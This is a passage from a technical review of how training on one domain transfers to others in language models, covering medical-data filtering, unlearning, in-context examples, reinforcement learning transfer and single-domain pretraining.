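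For the largest models, the slowdown on medical text was about 30-fold with the document filter and over 7,000-fold with token removal. Both filters became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models' loss on medical text followed a power law with a smaller exponent than the unfiltered models' loss, so extra compute improved their medical predictions more slowly.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes. When training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows as the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters.

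That second model is smaller than any in the reported series. The largest model used almost 900 times as much compute as the smallest, which has 61 million parameters, so a slowdown of 7,000 probably depends on extending the unfiltered curve well below its smallest point. The exact number is uncertain, but the measurements still imply a slowdown of at least several hundred. Token removal must also have worked at the smallest size. If larger filtered models did no worse than smaller ones, the slowdown grew no faster than compute, so it was already at least 8 for the smallest model.

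The slowdown may also overstate the drop in medical ability. Under both token treatments, training never rewards the model for predicting a medical word, so the model learns to give such words a low probability. This raises its loss on medical text even when it has the relevant knowledge. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this makes their method look better when measured by loss, so they also tested the largest models on questions.

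### Exam questions and free answers

They first fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on 122,000 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, mostly about reading, science and everyday reasoning. On medical exam questions from India and the United States, the filtered models scored close to chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the medical subjects in MMLU. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on the American questions and the MMLU medical subjects, and it slightly lowered scores in biology. Scores in other sciences and in the humanities barely changed.

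The exam results cover only one model size. Smaller unfiltered models did too badly on the exams for the filter's effect to be visible. The evidence that the distance grows with size therefore comes entirely from the loss.

In a second test, the models answered common health questions, and another language model judged the answers. It rated answers from models trained with token filtering three to four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's. The paper reports a tenfold drop in correctness in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another. Document filtering lowered the ratings less than token filtering did.

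In some answers, the filtered models reproduced the form of health advice from general text, with lists of causes and warning signs, but got the content wrong. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, several filtered models treated a cold as a low temperature. The model trained with the document filter did better on some questions, and could still name chemotherapy, radiation and surgery as treatments for lung cancer.

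### What the filters missed

The document filter left a lot of medical text in the training data, and about half of the tokens it removed were not medical. According to the token classifier, 37 per cent of documents were more than one-tenth medical. The document filter removed only 18 per cent of documents, so at least 19 per cent were more than one-tenth medical and remained. Its slowdown of 30 therefore reflects both transfer from other text and learning from the remaining medical text.

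The token filter also made mistakes, disagreeing with the reference labels about 11 per cent of the time. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, the slowdown fell quickly at first and then levelled off. A better filter would probably have given a larger slowdown, so the filtered models' remaining medical ability is an upper limit on what they gained by transfer from non-medical text.

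Starting the filter after 40 per cent of training made it about ten times less effective. In the translation experiments of Qorib and colleagues, by contrast, a model that saw translations only at the start of training later lost the ability to translate. The results may differ because the masked models still read medical words in their training text, even though they no longer learned to predict them.

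As models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened for predicting medical text but narrowed for recognizing it. Recognition was measured by training a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to tell medical tokens from others. The classifier worked less well for small models trained with token filtering than for unfiltered models of the same size, but this gap closed with size. The filtered models were much worse at a finer distinction, between articles on neurology and on infectious disease, though this was tested only on models with 61 million parameters.

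*Deep ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) and *Enhancing model safety through pretraining data filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) filtered out whole documents to suppress knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Rathi and Radford's summary, filtering suppressed the targeted abilities effectively in both studies, so general knowledge did not fill in what the filter had removed. In *Deep ignorance*, a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters was ten times as resistant to fine-tuning on the removed material as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. But filtering gave little protection when someone retrieved the missing information and put it in the prompt. General training had evidently taught the model enough to use such information, but not enough to supply it.

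### Recovering the domain by fine-tuning

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their filtered models on medical articles until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. Larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining compute. But pretraining compute grew almost 900-fold over the series, so the absolute amount of fine-tuning could still have risen.

Another method, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a domain. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed 13 times fewer tokens to recover than the model trained with token removal, and 1.5 times fewer than the one trained with the document filter. It recovered faster even though it began with a much higher loss on medical text, so a high loss before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much data someone would need to restore an ability.

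These results come closer to measuring the value of data than the compute slowdown does, because they count target-domain data. But without models trained from scratch on medical text for comparison, they cannot show how much of that text the general pretraining replaced.

### Reconciling the slowdown with the 2021 exponent

In the 2021 law, effective data transferred grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.38. The medical experiments found a distance that widens with model size, which does not directly contradict this because the two results compare different things. The 2021 comparison gives both models the same small amount of target data, whereas in the medical experiments the larger unfiltered models were trained on more medical text.

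Model size rises about 30-fold from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. If the 2021 exponent held for medicine, the data value of general pretraining would rise about 3.6-fold over that range. An unfiltered model's supply of actual medical text would rise 30-fold, because its training tokens grow in proportion to its parameters. The data value of general pretraining could therefore grow steadily and still shrink relative to the amount of medical text an unfiltered model sees.

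The loss curves lead to the same conclusion. Suppose that the loss on the removed domain falls as C^(-a) for filtered models and C^(-b) for unfiltered ones, where C is compute and a is smaller than b. Suppose also that the two losses are equal at one unit of compute. An unfiltered model matches a filtered model of compute C when its own compute is C^(a/b). Dividing C by this gives

slowdown = C^(1 - a/b)

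Both models improve, but the slowdown grows without limit. The table uses a starting loss of 4, a = 0.05 and b = 0.10. With these values of a and b, the slowdown is the square root of compute.

| Compute | Filtered loss | Unfiltered loss | Difference in loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 2.52 | 0.65 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 1.59 | 0.93 | 100 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
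| 10 billion | 1.26 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 100,000 |

At a compute of 10,000, for example, the filtered model's loss is 2.52. The unfiltered model reached that loss at a compute of 100, so the slowdown is 100-fold. In the last two rows, the difference in loss shrinks while the slowdown keeps rising, so whether the distance grows or shrinks can depend on which of the two is used to measure it.

The example leaves out the part of the loss that no model can remove. As the unfiltered model's loss approaches that minimum, each further drop takes much more compute, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a very large slowdown.

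The ratio of 0.5 between the exponents in the example is close to what the document filter implies. If one power law holds over the whole range and there was already some slowdown at the smallest size, a 30-fold slowdown after a 900-fold increase in compute means that 1 - a/b is at most 0.5, so the filtered exponent was at least half the unfiltered one. Leaving code out of Dolma similarly lowered the exponent on HumanEval, but that exponent is for data rather than compute.

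The 2021 law also says nothing about what happens when the pretraining text grows along with the model. Developers now usually increase both, but Hernandez and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed and so did not test this. Suppose that the text grew in proportion to the parameters, N, and that the additional text contributed nothing to transfer. Effective data transferred would still rise as N^0.38, but the amount of text would rise as N, so the transfer per character of pretraining text would change as

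N^0.38 / N = N^(-0.62)

In a model ten times larger, each character of pretraining text would be worth about a quarter as much target data. This pessimistically assumes that adding pretraining text doesn't itself increase transfer, though more English probably does help with Python to some extent. If effective data transferred also grew as a power of the amount of pretraining text, the exponent would have to be at least 0.62 for the value per character not to fall.

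### Cases in which the distance narrowed

The medical result does not hold for every removed domain. Two earlier experiments also compared filtered and unfiltered models at more than one size. To test translation, Briakou and colleagues removed all detected non-English text from PaLM's data. To test code, Zhao and colleagues removed standalone programs. The table shows translation scores in BLEU and the percentage of HumanEval problems solved.

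| Removed material | Model size | Filtered | Unfiltered | Filtered as a share of unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-English text | 1 billion | 1.1 | 12.5 | 9% |
| Non-English text | 8 billion | 17.3 | 24.0 | 72% |
| Standalone code | 1 billion | 2.4 | 24.4 | 10% |
| Standalone code | 5 billion | 25.0 | 48.8 | 51% |

Absolute skill rose a great deal with model size in both translation and programming. In translation, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models narrowed from 11.4 points to 6.7. In programming, the gap stayed at 22 to 24 points, although the filtered model's score grew fivefold as a share of the unfiltered model's. The model with 5 billion parameters and no standalone code scored about the same as the one with 1 billion parameters and code. If the two trained on the same number of tokens, filtering out the code caused a compute slowdown of about 5, far below the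 slowdowns for medicine.

The filters may explain part of the contrast. Both probably left some of the removed domain in the data, and a larger model may learn more from what remains, which would look like growing transfer. The tests also differ, because scores cannot fall below zero and loss has no such floor. A small model that solves almost no problems can't score much lower, however far behind it is. Medicine may also depend more on specific facts missing from other text, but none of these experiments separates that explanation from the others.

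### Examples from another domain in the prompt

Transfer can also happen through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether worked examples from one kind of reasoning problem help a model solve another kind. They used 12 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters.

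The problems came from six benchmarks: four that test formal or logical deduction, one of analytical puzzles from a law school admission test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each question, the researchers searched another benchmark for similar problems and put them in the prompt with their solutions. They searched in three ways, including by keywords and by comparing numerical representations of the problems' meaning. They then compared the model's accuracy with and without these examples.

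Results were unstable for models with 3 billion to 7 billion parameters, where more examples from another domain often did not help and sometimes lowered scores. For models with 12 billion to 32 billion parameters, scores mostly rose with the number of examples. Liu and colleagues describe this as a threshold, above which a model can reliably use examples from another domain. The caption of the graph behind this claim describes a correlation with model size, so it is unclear whether the graph shows the effect of model size or of the number of examples.

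The detailed results for Gemma 3 allow a check on the general pattern. Five of the benchmarks supplied examples and all six served as targets, which gives 25 pairs of different benchmarks. The table summarizes the results for search by meaning, with averages in percentage points.

| Gemma 3 model | Pairs in which examples lowered the score | Average change | Average change on logical deduction puzzles |
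|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 13 of 25 | -0.2 | +0.1 |
| 12 billion | 10 of 25 | +1.3 | +4.4 |
| 27 billion | 5 of 25 | +3.1 | +9.8 |

The benefit grew with size, but about half of the largest model's total gain came from one benchmark of logical deduction puzzles, where examples from a benchmark of deductive proofs raised the model's score by 12.3 points. On school mathematics the average change was close to zero, and the model already solved 93 per cent of the problems without examples. Search method mattered more for the smaller model. With keyword search, examples from other logic benchmarks lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the deduction puzzles by almost 20 points but raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score by 6 to 9 points.

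Many of the smaller gains are within the noise. A model's score without examples should be the same whichever benchmark supplies the examples. But for the 4-billion-parameter model on the deduction puzzles, the published changes imply a baseline that varies from 56 to 63 per cent. For the largest model on the law school puzzles it varies from 35 to 40 per cent, so the apparent gain of 2 to 6 points from one source may come only from an unusually low baseline.

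Liu and colleagues think that larger models can recognize when two domains share a reasoning structure, while smaller ones are distracted by differences in wording. To test this, they took the puzzles that the largest model solved only with examples and had another language model classify the reasoning structure of each puzzle and example. Most of the retrieved examples had one of a few structures, and the results varied with the search method. But this analysis leaves out the puzzles that the examples failed to fix or made worse, so it cannot show that a matching structure caused the gains. The examples might also have helped by showing the model how to lay out a solution.

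The study measures a change in absolute skill but doesn't provide evidence of transfer from training. The models had already trained on broad datasets that probably included mathematics and logic, and the experiment tested how well they used new examples. It also didn't test examples from the target domain, so it can't show whether larger models get closer to the benefit those examples would give.

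### Fluid simulations and other exceptions

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of size more cleanly by pretraining models with 9 million, 32 million and 121 million parameters on the same fluid simulations. Larger models generally had lower errors after fine-tuning on eight examples from a new set of simulations. Before any fine-tuning, the largest model sometimes did worse than a smaller one. The researchers suspect it had fitted the pretraining simulations too closely.

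In the same study, a lower error on the pretraining data did not guarantee a lower error on new simulations. Without fine-tuning, adding more varied simulations improved results more reliably than making the model larger. If the same is true elsewhere, a developer who sees a specialist model improve in its own field cannot assume that it also transfers better to other fields.

The improvement after fine-tuning is evidence about absolute skill, since a larger model might learn more from eight examples whatever its pretraining. The main comparison with models trained from scratch, which gave the 8-to-16-fold saving in examples, used models with about 32 million parameters, so it does not show whether that saving grows with size.

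The value of pretraining data does not always rise with model size. In Li, Bonassi and colleagues' study of heart recordings, the exponents on model size were negative, which implies that pretraining was worth less target data to larger models. In ATLAS, larger models showed more transfer, mainly because a second language interfered less.

### How far these sizes are from frontier models

The models in these experiments are small. The largest had 1.8 billion parameters in the medical filtering study, 121 million in the fluid study and 32 billion in the study of examples in prompts. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, almost 100 times as many as the largest model in the medical study. Training a model of GPT-3's size on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 9,000 times as much compute as training that medical model, whereas the models in the medical study span only a 900-fold range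 of compute.

If the slowdown for the document filter continued to rise as the square root of compute, it would reach nearly 3,000 for a model with 175 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse instead, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a removed domain from the few passages that a filter misses, or from a handful of examples that a search tool brings into its prompt. The filter would then become less effective as models grew beyond some size.

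In the translation results, the larger model kept far more of its ability after filtering, which makes the first possibility plausible. The second fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that retrieved information can defeat a document filter, and also fits the larger models' better use of examples from other domains. Neither result shows where a turning point would be, and Rathi and Radford call for scaling laws that extend beyond 7 billion parameters.

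## Does reinforcement learning on one domain carry over to others?

Since 2025, developers have done much of their specialized training by reinforcement learning, usually on mathematics, code or puzzles, because a program can check the answers. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often 8 or 16, and the program marks them. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. The transfer laws from pretraining don't cover this, because they are stated in tokens of text given to the model, and here the model trains on text it wrote itself.

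Transfer could also work differently because right-or-wrong marks carry so little information. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models on about 1.6 million attempts at mathematics problems. Each mark carries at most one bit, so the marks held at most about 200 kilobytes in total, less than the text of a typical novel. Training on them can make a model use some of its existing ways of answering more often, but it can hardly teach the model medicine. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already has, training on one domain could improve several others at once, but only those it had learned about in pretraining.

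### One model and four domains

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. The domains were mathematics, multiple-choice science, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and a mixture of 36 other kinds of puzzle. The table shows each model's gain on each test, in percentage points, between the first and last training steps.

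| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved logic only a little. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the model had seen a lot of mathematics but few logic puzzles in pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out its mathematical ability.

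The gains on the science test, GPQA, probably came from the model learning to finish and present an answer. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The model began at 8 to 11 per cent, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the marking program could read. It reached 19.6 per cent after mathematics training and 21.5 per cent after logic training, both still below chance. Some of the gain in mathematics may have the same cause.

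The order of training also matters. In a separate evaluation, a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3 per cent on mathematics and 40.8 per cent on science. A model trained in the reverse order scored 77.8 and 25.4 per cent. Mathematics training therefore helped a model learn science afterwards, but undid much of the science a model had already learned.

### Learning the format

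Three things could carry over from reinforcement learning: the habit of answering in the expected format, reasoning habits such as checking and backtracking, and knowledge. Most benchmark scores do not separate their effects.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, one only pretrained and the other also tuned to follow instructions. The pretrained model solved 0.3 per cent of a set of logic-grid puzzles. Reinforcement learning on code raised this to 31.2 per cent, and reinforcement learning on competition mathematics raised it to 21.5 per cent. These gains may not show strong transfer, because the instruction-tuned version solved 31.5 per cent before any reinforcement learning.

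Training on code lowered the plain model's score on MATH500 from 56.4 to 50.8 per cent but raised the instruction-tuned model's from 69.0 to 72.0. Li, Pan and colleagues traced the plain model's losses partly to answers in a format that the marking program could not read. Training on mathematics raised the plain model's score on HumanEval from 70.1 to 82.0 per cent but lowered its score on MBPP, the other Python test, from 64.8 to 39.2. Only the MBPP prompts included worked examples, so the training may have changed how the model responded to prompts more than how well it programmed.

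Studies that train on games also have to distinguish better reasoning from better formatting. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on simple games improved performance on visual mathematics more than supervised fine-tuning did, and different games helped with different topics. For example, a game about rotating objects helped with questions on angles and lengths. Better formatting alone should help all topics about equally, so it would not explain this difference. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains models to play competitive games against themselves and then tests them on mathematics. It gives the untrained model worked examples in the prompt, which helps to stop formatting errors from making that model look weaker than it is.

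### Habits of reasoning and knowledge

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, separated reasoning habits from knowledge by training a model without mathematics. They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on another model's solutions to four kinds of puzzle. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on the same kinds of puzzle and tested it on 100 olympiad problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved at least once in 32 attempts, and how often an automatic classifier found each of three reasoning habits per solution.

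| Training stage | Problems solved | Checking | Trying a hypothesis | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16 | 0.1 | about 0 | about 0 |
| After fine-tuning on puzzle solutions | 23 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning | 29 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.08 |

Puzzle solutions can't have taught the model olympiad mathematics, so the gains must come from better use of what it already knew. Imitation introduced the habits of checking, calculating, exploring and backtracking, and reinforcement learning then made the model check and calculate more but explore and backtrack less. Maniparambil and colleagues restored some of the exploration by adding a reward for unusual correct solutions, and the model then solved 36 per cent.

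Each step up amounts to six or seven problems out of 100, which is little evidence on its own. The published counts also disagree slightly. The final model reportedly solved 29 problems that the starting model could not and failed 5 that the starting model had solved, a net gain of 24, but the score rose by only 20. The final model also scored higher than the fine-tuned one on two other sets of mathematics problems, by 3 and 6 points.

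Tests of specialized knowledge show much less transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 released models with the models they were trained from. On average, models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on medical, legal, financial and fact-checking questions.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues included HEAD-QA, a set of healthcare exam questions, among their tests. Models are scored on it by the probability they give each answer and can't write out their reasoning, which limits the role of reasoning habits. After mathematics training, Qwen3-14B-Base's score rose from 36.1 to 37.0 per cent, while its score on a planning benchmark that let it reason at length rose from 54.3 to 66.1. This fits the idea that training transfers reasoning habits but not knowledge. The separation isn't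 perfect, though, because the model gained 13.5 points on a test of common sense about time that was scored the same way as HEAD-QA.

### The same training on two models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, 8 improved for Qwen and only 4 for Gemma. Whether performance in another domain rises or falls therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the two domains. After training, Qwen's score on a safety test of when to refuse requests also fell from 74.0 to 66.3 per cent.

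The researchers explain such results with a simple theory. They treat an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution, and suppose that training changes how often the model chooses each strategy. With one training problem, the probability of choosing strategy z on a new problem becomes proportional to

P(z) · r(z)^c

P(z) is the probability of strategy z before training, r(z) is the factor by which training changed the strategy's probability on the training problem, and c measures how similarly the model represents the two problems. Suppose the model solved the training problem by search half the time and by algebra half the time, and training raised search to 90 per cent. Then r is 1.8 for search and 0.2 for algebra. On a new problem with c = 0.5, the model's use of search would rise from 20 to 43 per cent. Its success rate there would roughly double if only search works, and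 fall from 80 to 57 per cent if only algebra works.

In this theory, transfer and forgetting both happen because training reweights strategies the model already has and never creates new ones. The theory assumes a much simpler model than a transformer, so it shows that reweighting could produce the observed pattern but not that it did. For each of 240 questions, the researchers compared 16 answers from Qwen before training with 16 from after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the theory. However, 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the untrained model's 16. These strategies may not be new, because a strategy that a model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

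Giving the models many more attempts is a better test of whether they already had an ability. Mathematics training raised Qwen's single-attempt success rate on BoxNet puzzles from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, its single-attempt success rate doubled, but the share it solved within 1,024 attempts fell from 90 to 83 per cent, a difference of two problems. The training therefore expanded the range of problems Qwen could solve more on an unrelated puzzle than in mathematics, where it could already solve nearly all the problems before this training if given enough attempts.

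### Model size and the amount of training

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from each of six domains. At both sizes, the models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains. They improved substantially at logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a program will do) only after training on the same kind of problem. Gains were smaller on harder tests of mathematics and code than on easy ones.

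They also trained a model of each size on all six domains together, using a larger dataset, and compared these models with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained from the same starting point but mainly on mathematics. This roughly measures how the gap caused by narrow training changes with model size. The table shows scores in per cent. LiveCodeBench is a set of harder programming problems, and HiTab is a set of questions about tables.

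| Test | 7 billion, mathematics | 7 billion, six domains | 32 billion, mathematics | 32 billion, six domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.4 | 82.6 | 84.3 | 90.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.5 | 16.5 | 22.0 | 29.3 |
| HiTab | 54.1 | 74.2 | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 1.0 | 39.4 | 0.5 | 45.2 |

As model size increased, the gap narrowed on the programming tests, barely changed on tables and widened on logic puzzles. The mathematics model's higher scores at 32 billion parameters may come from better pretraining, but this can't be checked because the table has no scores from before reinforcement learning. The training recipes also differed, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would be.

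Hu, Zhu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They report that as models grew, gains in the training domain rose by 16.5 per cent more than gains outside it, and they attribute this to overfitting. There is reason for caution, though, because comparisons between released models evidently reflect much besides transfer. In one family of code models in their table, performance outside the training domain changed by +2.6 points at 3 billion parameters, -23.3 at 7 billion and +24.3 at 14 billion. Eight of the 18 models got worse in the domain they were trained on.

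Their controlled runs are more informative. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects. None improved significantly on the other two domains combined, although the mathematics model did get better at code. The starting model had already learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which may have left little for further training to improve. When they repeated the mathematics run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it gained 1.4 points outside mathematics. This gain was small but statistically significant by their own test, so the lack of transfer was not universal.

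In Hu, Zhu and colleagues' mathematics run, the model improved more in mathematics than in other domains, and this gap grew with the number of training steps before levelling off. Training on harder problems can also favour the training domain. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues kept only the difficult mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 15.8 to 21.7 per cent on AIME 2024 but fell from 82.3 to 73.1 per cent on the HumanEval coding benchmark.

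### The dispute over generalization

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview that researchers use reinforcement learning to help models do well on evaluations, but that this doesn't improve how the models generalize, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that AI companies would not need to pay doctors and other experts to write questions and example answers for particular abilities if models had the core learning ability of a general intelligence.

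Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes the opposite view. He told Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview that his company sees plenty of generalization, according to the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. The commentary largely agrees, arguing that training needs tasks with checkable answers but that the results often carry over to other tasks, though less well.

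The published experiments support part of each view. In all four columns of Yang, Wang and colleagues' table, models gained most from training on the domain being tested. A company that wants the best possible score would therefore pay for expert data even if transfer were substantial, which weakens the argument that such spending shows transfer is small. But training on other domains improved logic and puzzle scores by only a small fraction of what training directly on those domains did, which is hard to reconcile with a general improvement in reasoning.

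Reinforcement learning on a broader range of subjects does not always carry over to other domains either. *General-Reasoner* (2025) trained on questions from subjects including physics, chemistry and finance, using a second model to check the answers, and reported better results than earlier methods on 12 benchmarks. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested its 7-billion-parameter model on logic-grid puzzles, it scored 0.07 per cent, against 39.4 per cent for their own model, which had trained on such puzzles. They regard General-Reasoner and a similar project, Nemotron-CrossThink, as confined to scientific and technical problems.

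Transfer seems strongest between tasks that work alike. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in six settings that require dealing with another party. The two largest gains across settings were between two kinds of price negotiation. Training on one raised the score on the other from 0.17 to 0.49, and training in the reverse direction raised the score from 0.32 to 0.50. Training on either of two settings about dividing up goods also raised the score on the other, but by less.

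Much of the disagreement comes from differences in starting models. Reinforcement learning carries over well when the model was pretrained on a lot of text about the target domain but does not yet use that knowledge reliably. A model that has already been tuned to reason has less to gain. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 reasoning models and found that gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks for some models but not others.

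### Is there a scaling law for it?

Researchers have fitted laws for how performance grows with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues proposed this one in 2025:

R(C) = R_0 + (A - R_0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the score, C the compute, R_0 the starting score and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible improvement, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Far from the ceiling, each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of points.

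Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted both laws to tests inside and outside the training domain. They used the first 200 training steps to predict scores up to step 350, which is nearly twice the compute. The predictions worked well on mathematics and on the average of all the tests, but were less reliable on code and planning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's loss at the end of pretraining predicted its score after reinforcement learning better than it predicted its score before.

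These all describe how one model's score on a test changes with compute, but have no term for how much training on the target domain the other domain replaces. None of the studies covered here fits a law for transfer, though the 2021 method suggests how to build one. Researchers would train one copy of a model on mathematics and then on a limited number of logic problems, and another copy on logic alone. The effective data transferred is the number of extra logic problems the second copy needs to match the first. In Yang, Wang and colleagues' experiment, for example, the mathematics run ended at 30.3 per cent on logic, and the logic run passed that score on its way to 97.7. The number of logic problems the logic run had used when it reached 30.3 per cent would be the effective data transferred from mathematics.

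A scaling law for transfer would need to measure how much training in one domain counts as training in another, at several model sizes and with several amounts of training on each domain. It would also need a control for format, such as a short first stage that teaches every model to present its answers correctly. Otherwise, the measured benefit of mathematics training would include the benefit of learning to fill in an answer box. *GlyphBench* (2026) uses part of this design. It trains copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model on games, mathematics or code and tests them all on the same reasoning problems. However, it uses only one model size, and its mathematics run repeats 100 problems, so it might understate how much mathematics training can transfer.

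## Would training on one domain alone yield general reasoning?

Reinforcement learning on one domain mostly brings out abilities that a model acquired in pretraining, and pretraining usually covers many kinds of text. To find out how much a model can learn from one domain alone, researchers would have to train a frontier-size model from scratch on a single domain, such as DNA, chess, mathematics or code.

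"General reasoning" covers at least in-context learning (learning patterns from the prompt), multi-step inference (reaching an answer through steps that build on one another, as in a proof) and knowledge of the world expressed in language. A model could have one of these without the others. For example, a genome model might be very good at in-context learning and still be unable to answer any question about France.

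### The argument that one domain is enough

To predict a rich sequence well, a model must work out from context what kind of sequence it is, keep track of what has happened so far and notice repetition. These operations are useful in almost any domain, and larger models can learn more of them. If prediction alone forces a model to learn such general operations, the choice of domain matters little as long as the domain is rich enough. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) takes this idea furthest, conjecturing that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity.

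Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, gives a mathematical version that builds on older work on universal prediction. Take a large class of computer programs that generate sequences at random. Give each program c a weight p(c), and let p_c(x) be the probability that it generates the sequence x. A predictor that mixes all the programs gives x the probability

m(x) = the sum over all c of p(c)·p_c(x)

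No term in the sum is negative, so m(x) is at least as large as the term for any single program. Taking negative logarithms gives

-log2 m(x) ≤ -log2 p_c(x) - log2 p(c)

The left side is the mixture's total loss on the sequence, in bits. If program c generated the sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's by at most -log2 p(c), however long the sequence is. For a program with weight 2^(-1000), the excess is at most 1,000 bits, or a thousandth of a bit per character over a million characters. A transformer trained on samples from the mixture should learn to imitate the mixture's predictions, and could then predict data from sources that were not in its training data.

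The bound is less useful for facts. Under the usual weighting, -log2 p(c) is roughly the length of the program in bits. A short program can produce nested brackets or repeated motifs, but a program that writes accurate medical articles has to contain the medical facts. If the shortest such program were a billion bits long, the bound would allow a billion bits of extra loss, far more than a prompt could offset.

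The argument is also about a mixture of very many sources, while a genome or a collection of chess games is a much narrower sample. The argument therefore applies to a single domain only if that domain contains a wide variety of patterns.

### The argument that it is not

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, distinguish contingent information, meaning the particular facts and symbols of one dataset, from universal structure, such as copying, recursion and nesting. They split the data term of the usual scaling law in two:

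L = L_inf + A·N^(-a) + B·D_c^(-b) + C·D_u^(-g)

D_c is the effective amount of contingent information about the target domain, and D_u is the effective amount of universal structure. Training on another domain can raise D_u but adds almost nothing to D_c, so the loss levels off no matter how much of that training is added. The formula fails if D_c is zero, because the B term becomes infinite. Cowsik and colleagues avoid this by treating that term as a constant for each dataset.

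Another objection is that a model trained on one domain may learn only tricks specific to that domain. A chess model can do fairly well by memorizing openings, and a genome model by recognizing common repeats. If Dai and Zheng's theory of data mixing is right, a larger specialist model would use its extra capacity to learn rare skills in its own field, without becoming more general.

### A genome model and a language model on the same puzzles

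DNA is a good test of these arguments because it contains no human language. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen3 language models with Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next nucleotide (A, C, G or T) in DNA sequences. The comparison covers Evo2 models with 1 billion, 7 billion and 40 billion parameters and five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion, none of them instruction-tuned. The largest models in the two families took similar amounts of compute to train, about 2.25 × 10^24 operations for Evo2 and 3.2 × 10^24 for Qwen3.

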